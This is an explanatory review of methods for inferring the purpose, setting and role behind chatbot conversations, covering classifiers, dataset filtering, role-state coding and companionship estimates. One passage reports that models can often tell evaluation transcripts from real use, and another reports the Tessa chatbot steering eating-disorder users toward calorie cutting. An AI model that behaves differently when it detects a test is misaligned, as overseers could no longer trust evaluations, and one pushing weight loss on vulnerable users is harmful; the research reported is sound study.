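Requests like the one about Dr Novak are common. Writing made up 40% of work messages in June 2025, and in about two thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Since 27% of all messages were classified as work, work writing was about 11% of all messages (0.40 × 27%). If a fifth of it was actually private, the true work share would be about 25%. Work emails misclassified as private would make the true share higher. With errors of this size, most use of consumer accounts would still not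 be for work.

The fall over time is also fairly reliable if users kept giving as much context as before, but they may not have. A user who expects the chatbot to remember her job from earlier conversations has less reason to mention it, so her work messages would look more like private ones.

A two-way split also groups very different conversations together as non-work. With OpenAI's categories, a student's email to her supervisor and a patient's email to a doctor would both count as non-work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Anthropic's three categories of work, coursework and personal use. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country they studied, and coursework was about as common as work.

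Companies don't all use the O*NET database of occupations in the same way. According to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both had a model pick the best-fitting O*NET activity for each conversation, but OpenAI then reported broader groups of activities, while Microsoft reported the activities themselves. Anthropic's researchers arranged O*NET tasks, which are narrower than activities, in a three-level hierarchy and had Claude place conversations in it. The companies' results can therefore differ because of the level of detail as well as because of their users.

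### Adding the user's other conversations

A user's other conversations often provide context that a single email lacks. If the user who wrote to Dr Novak also asked for help with a literature review and a bibliography, she is probably a student.

Daepp and Slaughter (2026) built a classifier based on this idea in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*. They studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They included up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations.

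The categories, which come from research on how people spend their time, are schooling, paid work, household production, personal care and leisure. Household production covers tasks that people could pay someone else to do, such as cooking, home repairs and finding housing. The email about the broken boiler fits better there than in a catch-all category for everything that isn't work.

The classifier works in two steps. First, a language model reads all of a user's sampled conversations and writes a short summary of the user's circumstances. A model then receives this summary with one conversation, picks out relevant quotations, reasons about them, and chooses a category.

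Daepp and Slaughter added the summary after testing prompts on 590 conversations that two researchers had labelled and discussed, and they describe the improvement as substantial. On 756 new conversations, the finished classifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the summary. The improvement is in matching what researchers inferred, because nobody asked the users what they had been doing.

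The method can also introduce a new bias in the reported percentages, even when it improves the labels for individual conversations. Suppose a student sends ten ambiguous emails, seven for her course and three about her private life. A classifier that relies on her summary might label all ten as schooling. It would be right 70% of the time, which may well be better than it could do from the emails alone, but it would report a schooling share of 100% instead of 70%. Storing a 70% probability of schooling for each email would avoid this.

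The same bias could exaggerate differences between countries. In two thirds of the countries, schooling was the main purpose for most users, and it was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.69. If many of a country's users are students, their summaries will lead the classifier to label more ambiguous conversations as schooling, which makes the pattern steeper. This probably can't explain correlations this strong, because the purpose of many conversations is clear without a summary. Comparing the national shares when the classifier runs with and without the summaries would show how much the summaries affect them.

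Conditioning on a user's history also requires earlier conversations from the same user. After cleaning WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 scrambled internet addresses, or about 1.4 per address, so for most of WildChat there would be almost no history to summarise. Donated exports like those in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study are much more suitable, because they contain everything the person has kept.

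Summarising someone's life is more sensitive than labelling one email, because ten conversations that each reveal little may together reveal a person's job, illness and town. Daepp and Slaughter worked with conversations that software had stripped of personal details, and deleted the underlying data after applying the classifiers. This protected the users, but nobody can now relabel the same conversations with a better method.

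### Using data from outside the text

Some facts about the setting, such as the type of account, come from the operator's records. Chatterji and colleagues left out ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Education plans, so their 27% work share applies only to consumer accounts. An employer's account is good evidence of work, but employees also use it for personal matters, such as writing to their doctors, and many freelancers work from a free account.

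The location of the internet connection is another common clue. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* used the country field in WildChat-4.8M to select 37,845 conversations. This is a reasonable way to find people in Australia, but it includes visitors and misses Australians abroad.

OpenAI also linked usage to occupations. For a subset of about 130,000 users, Chatterji and colleagues combined message labels with job and education categories based on publicly available data, using a secure system that kept the researchers from seeing individual records. Educated users and people in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, but the kinds of activity were similar across jobs. Getting information was among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation, as was making decisions and solving problems.

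Users were linked to their professions only after their messages had been labelled, so the classifier couldn't use a person's profession to decide whether a particular email was work. A lawyer's message about a contract obviously concerns a job, but a message asking to move Thursday's cleaning visit could be from either the cleaner or the customer. If the classifier misses more of the cleaners' work than the lawyers', the comparison will overstate how much lawyers use ChatGPT for work relative to cleaners. People whose careers are publicly documented may also differ from those whose careers aren't.

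Telling the classifier the user's job before it labels the message might reduce these errors. In *When Less Is More*, annotators who knew the job agreed unusually well on what counted as work. But the same information could also lead the classifier to label personal messages as work, such as a lawyer's questions about the lease on her own flat.

Analysts sometimes infer facts about the user too. Chatterji and colleagues estimated users' gender from first names. Among active users whose names are commonly associated with one gender, about 80% had masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and 48% did by June 2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked their participants instead, which avoids errors from guessing gender by name but only works with people who agree to take part.

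The product and its settings can matter more than the user's details. Yan and colleagues criticise datasets of text collected through a single interface, because real chatbots differ in features that affect how people use them. A system prompt can show that the chatbot is a language tutor, and a connection to a hospital's appointment system suggests that the user works there or is a patient. Either would considerably narrow the possible purposes of the email to Dr Novak.

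Outsiders often can't see how a chatbot was set up, even when users share their conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 transcripts that users had donated, 496 of them from Character.AI, where users create their own characters. The transcripts did not include the settings that users or the platform had chosen, so a cold reply might be the model's default behaviour or what the user had asked of the character. The researchers therefore treat their Character.AI results as averages over many characters, which is sensible, but readers still can't separate the company's choices from the users'.

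This kind of data shows the setting of a conversation better than the user's motive. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Operators can easily count messages, but the count doesn't show whether someone opened the chatbot deliberately or out of habit.

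### Asking the organisation that uses the chatbot

When a company installs a chatbot for a particular job, its staff can explain the setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for gathering this knowledge before choosing a metric.

Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use an AI hiring tool. The tool ranks applicants, and staff can ask a chatbot about them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

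1. The team collects documents such as the organisation chart, the hiring workflow and the supplier's description of the tool. A language model can help search and summarise them.
2. The team interviews hiring staff, managers and senior leaders. Documents rarely mention time pressure, incentives or the ways people work around the official process, so Holmes and colleagues regard these interviews as essential.
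3. The team turns people's concerns into named constructs. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" becomes a question about productivity, and a worry about employees losing skills becomes one about over-reliance.
4. The team describes how the tool might produce each effect. For instance, busy recruiters may read only the applications at the top of the list, so the ranking affects decisions even if nobody trusts the scores.
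5. The team writes a "Context Brief". It sets out the people involved, the intended uses, the decisions at stake, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. It also separates questions that the model's outputs can answer from those that require watching the tool in use.

In the example, the operator has 1,000 employees and is quickly hiring many controllers for safety-critical posts in 20 regions. It intends to use the tool only to rank applicants before interviews.

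These facts would change how an analyst reads the log. Suppose a recruiter types "who are the best three in the north?" A text-only classifier would probably label this a request for information. An analyst who has the brief knows the answer may decide who gets an interview. If the recruiter asks the same question after the interviews, the analyst can tell from the brief that the recruiter is using the tool outside its intended purpose.

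Holmes and colleagues present the rail operator as an illustration rather than a trial, so there is no evidence yet that organisations with such a brief make better decisions than those without one. Managers may also describe the process they designed rather than the one their staff follow. Interviews at several levels, together with a sample of the logs, would help to reveal any difference.

The procedure suits products with a known operator and a limited purpose. It can't explain what hundreds of millions of people do with a general-purpose chatbot, because no organisation knows that. A company that runs one could still use the fifth step and state which of its published figures come from the text and which would need evidence from users.

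### Tests where the setting is known

Researchers rarely know a conversation's true purpose, so there is little evidence on how often any of these methods identifies it correctly. The clearest evaluations with known answers cover only one part of the setting, whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests of AI models and others from real interactions. The researchers knew from the source which kind each one was, and they asked both models and people to judge.

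The answers were scored by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chat.

The result shows that text can contain a lot of information about the setting, even when nobody states it. That model is now old, so newer ones may well have closed the gap. But the test was easier in one respect than working out why someone wants a polite email, because test questions often have a recognisable format. A patient and a secretary can send exactly the same sentence, and if the rest of the record is also identical, no reader, however capable, can tell which of them sent it.

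The timing of conversations is a weaker check on their inferred purpose. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. Researchers used a language model to analyse the users' messages in 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, fell by half over the winter break and declined again in the summer. Questions about work peaked mid-morning.

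If the model did not see the dates and times, this pattern is good evidence that the labels track real activity. It is weaker evidence that the label on any one conversation is accurate, because a classifier that missed half of all schoolwork throughout the year would still produce a curve with the right shape, only lower.

For a more direct test, researchers could ask people who donate their chat histories to give the purpose of a few recent conversations. They could then run one classifier on the text alone, again with a summary of the person's other conversations, and again with the person's job. Comparing the three sets of labels with the donors' answers would show how much each source of context adds and which labels it improves. People forget why they wrote some messages, so it would be best to ask within a day or two.

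### What the AI Observatory found when it removed non-work conversations

Analysts also use purpose labels to decide which conversations to count. If a company studies only work conversations, it excludes all those labelled private, including any work conversations mislabelled that way.

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere showed how much this can matter. Their project, the AI Observatory, combines conversations from seven existing collections, including WildChat, publicly shared Grok chats and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for trying out and comparing models. *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, by the journalist Eileen Guo, reports that the project contains 24,521 conversations, or 85,633 turns, between about 5,000 people and 52 models.

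Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre led the project's own report, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) summarises its findings. The researchers labelled messages, replies, turns and whole conversations using 145 features, then applied the method Anthropic had used to select work-related conversations for its economic research. That method would have dropped 48% of the collection, and the dropped conversations differed sharply from those it would have kept.

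| Content | Dropped conversations | Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

If the last column describes the 52% of conversations that the filter keeps, sexual content appears in about 9% of the whole collection (0.48 × 16.7% + 0.52 × 2.4%). A report based on the filtered data would put it at 2.4%, roughly a quarter of the true frequency. Health and relationships would be understated much less, at 31% instead of about 37%. The filtered data would therefore give a rough idea of how often people discuss their health, but it would badly mislead someone studying harassment.

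The filter also raises the share of the topics it keeps. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an early Anthropic study. They attribute part of the gap to different users and note that Anthropic counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task. If such a filter removed half of all conversations but none about programming, it would double programming's share. The gap is about eightfold, so a large difference between the products or their users would remain.

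### The companies' side

Selecting work conversations is a reasonable way to study work. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions, and that independent research matters. Anthropic's January 2026 index, which covered a million Claude.ai conversations, classified 46% of them as work and counted personal and educational use separately. Readers could therefore see that more than half of consumer use wasn't work, even though the index's main questions were economic.

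Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) agrees with critics that a few companies hold most of the data, and that the analyses these companies publish often answer their own questions rather than outsiders'. Anthropic tried to change this through a pilot with three outside groups, but the groups still saw only results that Anthropic had processed and reviewed.

OpenAI did not respond to Guo. Its global report on Signals presents regular aggregate statistics as a way to inform public debate without exposing anyone's messages. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold the size and make-up of the data a filter removed, since a company can publish those as percentages too.

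Reuel objects that nobody outside the companies can confirm their figures. The Observatory helps with this by releasing its labels, though not the raw chats, so researchers can test how different selection rules change the results. They can't use it to check the companies' percentages directly, because it contains different conversations.

### Who is missing from public collections

The Observatory's 48% describes only its own seven sources, and Anthropic's filter might drop a larger or smaller share of real Claude conversations. More than a quarter of the dropped conversations contain harassment and hate, which looks high for a mainstream product. Much of it probably comes from anonymous public services such as WildChat. But people who donate conversations may hold back the sensitive ones, which would make such content look rarer than it is.

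*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses WildChat, Yan and colleagues' collection of shared chats, and LMSYS-Chat, whose users tried the Vicuna demo or Chatbot Arena between April and August 2023. Because all three samples are self-selected, the paper does not use them to estimate how many AI users discuss politics.

The same caution applies to the Observatory's comparisons between models. It found that people used Grok heavily for news and politics, and that misinformation was concentrated there. But one of its sources is Grok chats that users had shared. People may share a political argument more readily than a request for a polite email, so the finding could partly reflect what people choose to share rather than how they use Grok. Researchers would need to compare several models within one collection to separate sharing habits from differences in use.

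Using the same labelling method across collections makes the effect of the source easy to see. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to label three collections with the Observatory's categories. ShareGPT is another collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The figures are the percentage of conversations that contain each kind of request.

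| Request | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 33.5 | 42.0 | 57.8 |
| Creating content | 77.4 | 57.3 | 79.5 |
| Editing and formatting | 24.6 | 17.2 | 38.2 |
| Analysing information | 35.0 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| Translation | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Editing, which would include the polite email, is more than twice as common in ShareGPT as in LMSYS-Chat. Part of the gap arises because a conversation can be counted under several kinds of request, and ShareGPT's conversations contain more kinds, perhaps because they are longer. Editing makes up 16% of ShareGPT's labels in the table and 11% of LMSYS-Chat's, which is a much smaller but still clear difference.

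Independent researchers also filter their data. Before drawing their sample of WildChat, Potts and Sudhof removed conversations that its metadata marked as explicit, adversarial or impossible to classify. This made sense for a study of how ordinary requests fail, but their failure rate, like Anthropic's work statistics, therefore leaves out much of the material that concerns safety researchers.

The Rutgers panel is far larger than the Observatory and follows the same people for a year. Health was its most common subject, at about one conversation in ten, ahead of work. The Observatory's much higher figures for health and relationships are compatible with this, because it counts any mention of a subject, while Rutgers counts only each conversation's main subject. A larger panel gives more precise figures for the people in it, but they all still had to agree to share their conversations.

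Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed published accounts of generative AI use and describe them as fragmented, with business reports, policy briefs and research papers often answering different questions by different methods. The reports would be much easier to compare if each included a short table giving the number of conversations at the start, the number removed by each rule, and the main subjects of the removed conversations. A company could run its existing safety classifiers on the conversations that a work filter removes and publish the totals without showing anyone the messages.

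## Inferring the role the model plays

An analyst can know where a conversation took place and what the user wanted without knowing what role the model played. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, launched a wellness chatbot called Tessa to help people cope with eating disorders. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tessa instead steered users towards cutting calories and monitoring their weight. Several users found this harmful, and the charity took Tessa offline.

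Role theory, a branch of social science, distinguishes between the prescribed role, which is what someone in a position is supposed to do, and the enacted role, which is what they actually do. A teacher's prescribed role is to teach, for example, but they may also act as a parent to some pupils. Tessa's prescribed role was supportive companion, but it acted as a weight-loss coach.

The prescribed role is usually written in the system prompt or the product's description, which outsiders often don't have. The enacted role has to be inferred from the replies. A log of Tessa's conversations would show the coaching, but a reader who didn't know the prescribed role might not recognise it as a failure, because the same advice could be appropriate from a slimming app's chatbot. Ting and colleagues add that tests of "drift" usually measure how far a model has moved from its assigned role without describing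 its new role.

### Choosing the most probable role

Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, state the inference problem formally. They fix a list of possible roles in advance and define two choices:

role from the prompt = the role r with the highest P(r | prompt)

role from the text = the role r with the highest P(r | text)

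Chang and colleagues study two roles, an assistant that edits a person's writing and a creator that writes from a brief idea. P(r | text) is the probability that the model played role r, given the text it produced. An essay the model edited and one it wrote can look alike, so the finished text may contain little evidence of which role the model played.

One solution is to add evidence of the role while the model is writing. Software infers the role from the prompt, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from a random half of its vocabulary. Each role has its own random half. A program can later count the words from each half and identify the role from a surplus too large to be chance. This method requires the operator's cooperation and can't be applied to existing logs. It also identifies the role that the prompt requested, even if the model did something else.

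Someone reading a log at least has the user's messages too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a role depends on two things:

P(role | text) is proportional to P(text | role) × P(role)

Suppose a chatbot answers a complaint about a bad week with "That sounds exhausting. I'm here if you want to talk," and that a model would reply like this 5% of the time when acting as an assistant and 40% of the time when acting as a companion. On a general-purpose chatbot that acts as an assistant in 90% of such exchanges and as a companion in the other 10%, the probability that it is acting as an assistant here is 53% (0.05 × 0.90 against 0.40 × 0.10). On an app where those shares are reversed, the same reply gives a 99% probability that the model is acting as a companion.

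Choosing the most probable role would label every such reply on the general-purpose chatbot as "assistant", although the model was acting as a companion in 47% of them. The inference can also be circular, because it requires P(role), the share of exchanges in which the model plays that role, and this is often the number the analyst is trying to find.

### Why one reply can fit several roles

Ting and colleagues quote a simulated therapist's three-sentence reply. The first sentence names the client's feeling, the second acknowledges how deeply the client felt judged, and the third asks what might be causing the feeling. The reply reflects, reassures and questions at once, and clients typically respond only to the question.

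Roles also differ in scale, from "friend", which describes a relationship that may last months, to "adviser", which can describe a single sentence. A friend, a counsellor or a housing officer might each have sympathised with the tenant and mentioned an advice service, as the model did. An annotator choosing among labels like these would have to guess at a relationship from one reply.

### Eight role states

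AROMA (A Role-Oriented Model of Analysis) describes each reply on two dimensions instead of using such titles. Orientation is whether the supporter asks, repeats back, acknowledges or advises. Support type is either nurturant, which attends to feelings and self-worth, or action-facilitating, which gives the person something to act on. The four orientations and two support types combine into eight "role states", shown here with invented replies to the tenant.

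| Role state | Orientation | Support type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Asking | Nurturant | "What has this month been like for you?" |
| Suggesting | Asking | Action | "Does your council have a housing team?" |
| Reflecting | Repeating back | Nurturant | "A month of chasing has worn you down." |
| Formulating | Repeating back | Action | "So this sounds like a breach of your lease." |
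| Affirming | Acknowledging | Nurturant | "You're handling this really well." |
| Relating | Acknowledging | Action | "I had the same trouble, and a formal letter helped." |
| Reframing | Advising | Nurturant | "Think of the letter as taking back control." |
| Directing | Advising | Action | "Send the letter by recorded post." |

The codebook includes tests for borderline cases. To tell repeating back from acknowledging, the annotator swaps the details of the person's story for unrelated ones. If the reply stops making sense, it was repeating back. To test for advising, the annotator removes the advice and checks whether anything meaningful remains. If a reply does several things, it gets the label of the dominant one. The user's next message can break a tie, so the label for what the model did can depend on how the user took it.

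Ting and colleagues applied the scheme to 7,515 conversations, with nearly 100,000 replies, from 13 public datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The conversations covered counselling, peer support and motivational interviewing, a method in which the supporter helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Formulating and Relating each made up less than 1% of replies, so most of the analysis uses the other six states.

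In conversations between people, counsellors most often explored (49% of replies) and peer supporters most often affirmed (42%). Supporters using motivational interviewing reflected in 36% of replies, compared with 21.5% in counselling. These differences match what each kind of support is meant to involve, which is some evidence that the labels are valid.

### What the agreement figures mean

Two of the researchers developed the definitions by coding several hundred replies in rounds, then each labelled 100 new ones. Next, they wrote prompts for a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its labels with theirs on the replies where both researchers had agreed.

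| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, person with person | 79% | 0.713 | – |
| Orientation, model with agreed labels | 81% | 0.734 | – |
| Support type, person with person | 81% | 0.333 | 0.740 |
| Support type, model with agreed labels | 91% | 0.540 | 0.889 |

The model's score of 0.734 covers only the 79 replies on which both researchers chose the same orientation, so it leaves out the hardest cases. On all 100 replies, the model's kappa was 0.686 with one researcher and 0.587 with the other. The model therefore agreed somewhat less with the researchers than they did with each other, though the sample is too small to be sure.

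For support type, the headline figure of 0.889 is an AC1, a statistic devised by Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of replies given one of the labels, averaged over the two annotators. About 83% of replies were nurturant, so the expected chance agreement is 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or 28%, under AC1 and 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, under kappa. With 81% raw agreement, AC1 is about 0.74 and kappa is about 0.33.

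The researchers preferred AC1 because kappa falls sharply when one label is very common, which is a recognised problem. But AC1 can overstate agreement then too. An annotator who answered "nurturant" every time would match a careful one on 83% of replies. Their kappa would be zero and their AC1 about 0.80, which is higher than the two researchers' own AC1 of 0.740. The model's kappa of 0.540 shows that it did better than that, but its AC1 of 0.889 alone makes the distinction between comfort and practical help look much more reliable than it is. An appendix to the paper gives both statistics.

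### Do AI supporters change roles less often?

Ting and colleagues then measured how often the role state changed from one reply to the next. It changed 62% of the time in conversations between two people, 36% in those classed as human–AI, and 52% in those between two AIs. They conclude that AI supporters are more rigid than people and settle into long runs of exploratory questions.

The comparison is seriously flawed because one of the datasets classed as human–AI, PsyDial-LLM, contains replies from human counsellors. Its creators used a language model only to rewrite the clients' messages, to protect their privacy. This dataset supplies about 86% of the human–AI replies the researchers kept for their comparisons. For their main statistical models, they capped each dataset at 2,000 replies, which would reduce its share to about a third. Unless they excluded it when calculating the 36%, that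 figure partly reflects replies written by people.

The AI–AI result also fits poorly with the idea that rigidity comes from the AI supporter. Those conversations had AI supporters too, yet their rate was closer to the human rate than to the human–AI rate. The datasets differ in language, instructions and type of support, any of which could affect the rate. In one human–AI dataset, for instance, GPT-4 was instructed to use motivational interviewing. Several of the human datasets contain role-played sessions or textbook dialogues, which may show more variety than ordinary support.

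Giving each reply a single label is also a problem because AI replies often combine several moves. If a chatbot reflects, reassures and then asks a question in every reply, and the user answers each time, the record will show one long run of Exploring. Single labels could also exaggerate the paper's most striking difference, that AI supporters' odds of reflecting rather than exploring were only 0.09 times those of human supporters. Labelling every move would show how much of the difference remains.

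A low rate of change also doesn't necessarily mean that a supporter gets stuck. A supporter that explores in 80% of its replies and divides the rest evenly among the other five states would change role only about 35% of the time, even if the order were random. Labelling mistakes, however, add changes that never happened. If 19% of orientation labels were wrong at random, a supporter that never changed orientation would appear to do so in up to a third of consecutive replies. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret as absolute rates.

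### When the prescribed role is known

Another of the team's experiments gives more direct evidence about the gap between prescribed and enacted roles. DeepSeek-V3 played the supporter in simulated conversations. Before each reply, software picked a role state based on patterns from human conversations and prompted the model to perform it. The classifier recognised the chosen role in 63–69% of replies, depending on the type of support.

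The model followed 88.5% of instructions to direct the user in roughly the first third of a conversation, but only 25% in the last third. For instructions to affirm the user, the figure rose from 52% to 73%. DeepSeek-V3 also did the labelling, so some mismatches between the instructed and labelled roles may be labelling errors. But the classifier was given at most three messages at a time, so there is no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall as the conversation grew longer, and the model probably did drift towards reassurance.

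Enacted roles can also shift over weeks. In one study from the audit in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, with a minimal system prompt meant to bring out the model's default behaviour. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. It also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users elsewhere when their distress came from within rather than from outside events. The classifier caught only about a third of the replies that set a boundary, pushed back or made a referral, so their true rate was probably higher than reported. Users may also have changed what they said, which would change the model's replies even if its general tendencies stayed the same.

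### Who leads the work

A role can also describe how a person and a model divide a task. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, report the Stanford study from Anthropic's pilot. Claude placed 244,959 conversations from its consumer chat service on a five-level scale:

1. The AI acts alone.
2. The human gives minimal input.
3. The human and the AI are equal partners.
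4. The human leads and the AI assists.
5. The human has complete control.

Level 4 accounted for 72% of conversations, and levels 1 and 2 together for 18.2%. Levels 1 and 2 were most common when people wanted a finished document, such as a slide presentation (58.7%) or a spreadsheet (42.9%), and rare when they wanted personal medical guidance (4.9%). Nearly every kind of task included conversations across the whole scale, so the task alone doesn't show how roles were divided.

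The label "human-led" is easy to misread because the scale probably captures who steers the conversation better than whose judgement decides the outcome. Someone with a medical question chooses what to ask but may then follow every piece of advice. Recording who decides what to do separately from who decides how to do it is more informative than naming one leader. In the boiler conversation, the tenant chose the goal and the deadline, and the model wrote the sentences. Anthropic separates these decisions in its study of Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

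The chat setting also makes a high figure more likely. In a chat window the model waits for the user after each reply, and the sample excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude can work alone for long stretches. The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how people and Claude divide work across all its products.

The researchers did little to test the labels. For each question, they compared a Claude model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and they revised the prompts until it reached 100% on the same ten. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, but it can't show how accurate the final prompt is on new conversations. They also checked that answers were spread across the categories, but random labels would easily pass that check.

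For another of their questions, the classifier found no actionable task in 34% of conversations, yet 98% of conversations received a level on the scale. It must therefore have assigned a division of labour to many conversations in which it found no task. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a discussion can have a leader without having a task, but the 72% would be easier to interpret if it were reported separately for conversations with and without a task.

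The figures also depend on the classification scheme. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of Claude conversations as "augmentation", meaning that people worked with the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The gap between 52% and 72% isn't evidence that people took more control over the following months, because the two schemes use different categories.

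### How common is companionship?

The companion role causes the most disagreement. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. Writing in *Harvard Business Review* the same year, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, based largely on online forum posts.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) gave figures much closer to OpenAI's. It classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

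Part of the gap arises because one measure counts topics and the other counts relationships. A woman who asks how to apologise to her sister is discussing a relationship, but she may be using the chatbot as she would an advice column. A man who chats to it every evening about football and dinner may regard it as a friend, although his messages would count as sport and cooking. The 1.9% therefore includes some people who don't treat the chatbot as a companion and misses some who do. The forum ranking has a similar problem because it combines therapy with companionship.

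Whether a share counts messages or users matters just as much. ChatGPT's average weekly user sent about 26 messages a week in summer 2025, and 1.9% of 26 is about half a message. The published figure is therefore compatible with about half of all users raising these subjects, if each sent one such message a week, or about 1% of users, if each sent 50. At 2.6 billion messages a day in total, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages a day.

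Sampling explains much of the rest. People post about experiences they find remarkable, and few would write a post about a chatbot tidying up an email. A ranking of posts is therefore good for discovering uses but poor evidence of how common they are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures leave out companion apps such as Replika, and OpenAI's study also excluded users who gave their age as under 18. *When Chatbots Accommodate* cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Those percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which are shares of messages rather than people and come from a different age group.

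The company logs are much better evidence than forum posts of what share of activity on a general-purpose chatbot is companionship, and they make it unlikely that companionship is the main use of ChatGPT or Claude. They are weak evidence of how many people have a chatbot companion. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment is more relevant to that question, but it is meant to identify worrying attachment, and many people may enjoy a chatbot's company without becoming that attached.

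For a better estimate, a company could ask a random sample of users how they regard the chatbot, then check whether those who call it a friend or partner also return to it over several weeks just to talk. Checking their use over several weeks matters because a relationship develops across conversations, and a classifier that is given only one message and the ten before it can easily miss that.

### Fiction and role play

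Fiction makes the enacted role harder to identify because the model plays two roles at once. If a user asks it to be a jealous boyfriend in a story, the model is both a partner, through the character, and a co-author. Some users want a story, some want a boyfriend and some want both, but their transcripts may look the same.

The audit of companion chatbots shows how much this distinction matters. The researchers kept 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing role play that had no connection to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful.

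| App | Donated | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 496 | 98 | 20% |
| Replika | 57 | 47 | 82% |
| Total | 553 | 145 | 26% |

The filter excluded 408 transcripts, some because they were role play and others only because they were short. It lowered Character.AI's share of the sample from 90% to 68%.

Filtering makes sense in a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, because a fictional detective's grief isn't the user's. But some people find it easier to talk about their own loneliness through a character, and a strict filter would remove those conversations. The filter also left some ambiguity, since the researchers grouped the remaining Replika conversations by content and described one of the two groups as extended venting or role play. One of the two groups from Character.AI, an app built around characters, was about help with coding. Researchers therefore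 can't reliably infer what role the model is playing for the user from the app or from whether the conversation is fictional.

Researchers could report results with and without role play and add a third category for cases they can't decide. They could also ask donors, who know whether they were speaking as themselves. Prevalence studies also need to state how they separate role play from creative writing. Anthropic excluded conversations about writing stories and fictional dialogues before counting emotional use, and counted a role play only if the user had sent at least four messages. Both rules are reasonable, but they make role play look rarer.

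### California's definition of a companion chatbot

Legislators have also had to define the role. California's SB 243, approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots (full text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, 2025). It defines these as systems that communicate in natural language, give adaptive and human-like responses, and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

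The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance
- video-game characters that can discuss only the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses

The definition depends mainly on what a system can do, so it could still cover an operator that assigns its chatbot the role of homework helper, or one whose chatbot rarely acts as a companion. The 0.4% figure for games and role play on ChatGPT therefore has little bearing on whether the definition covers ChatGPT.

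The lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that the bill might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with fairly innocuous purposes, while the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims emphasised that customer-service and other transactional bots were exempt. Much may depend on the word "only" in the first exclusion, because it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a shop's chatbot that handles refunds but also talks to a customer about their divorce.

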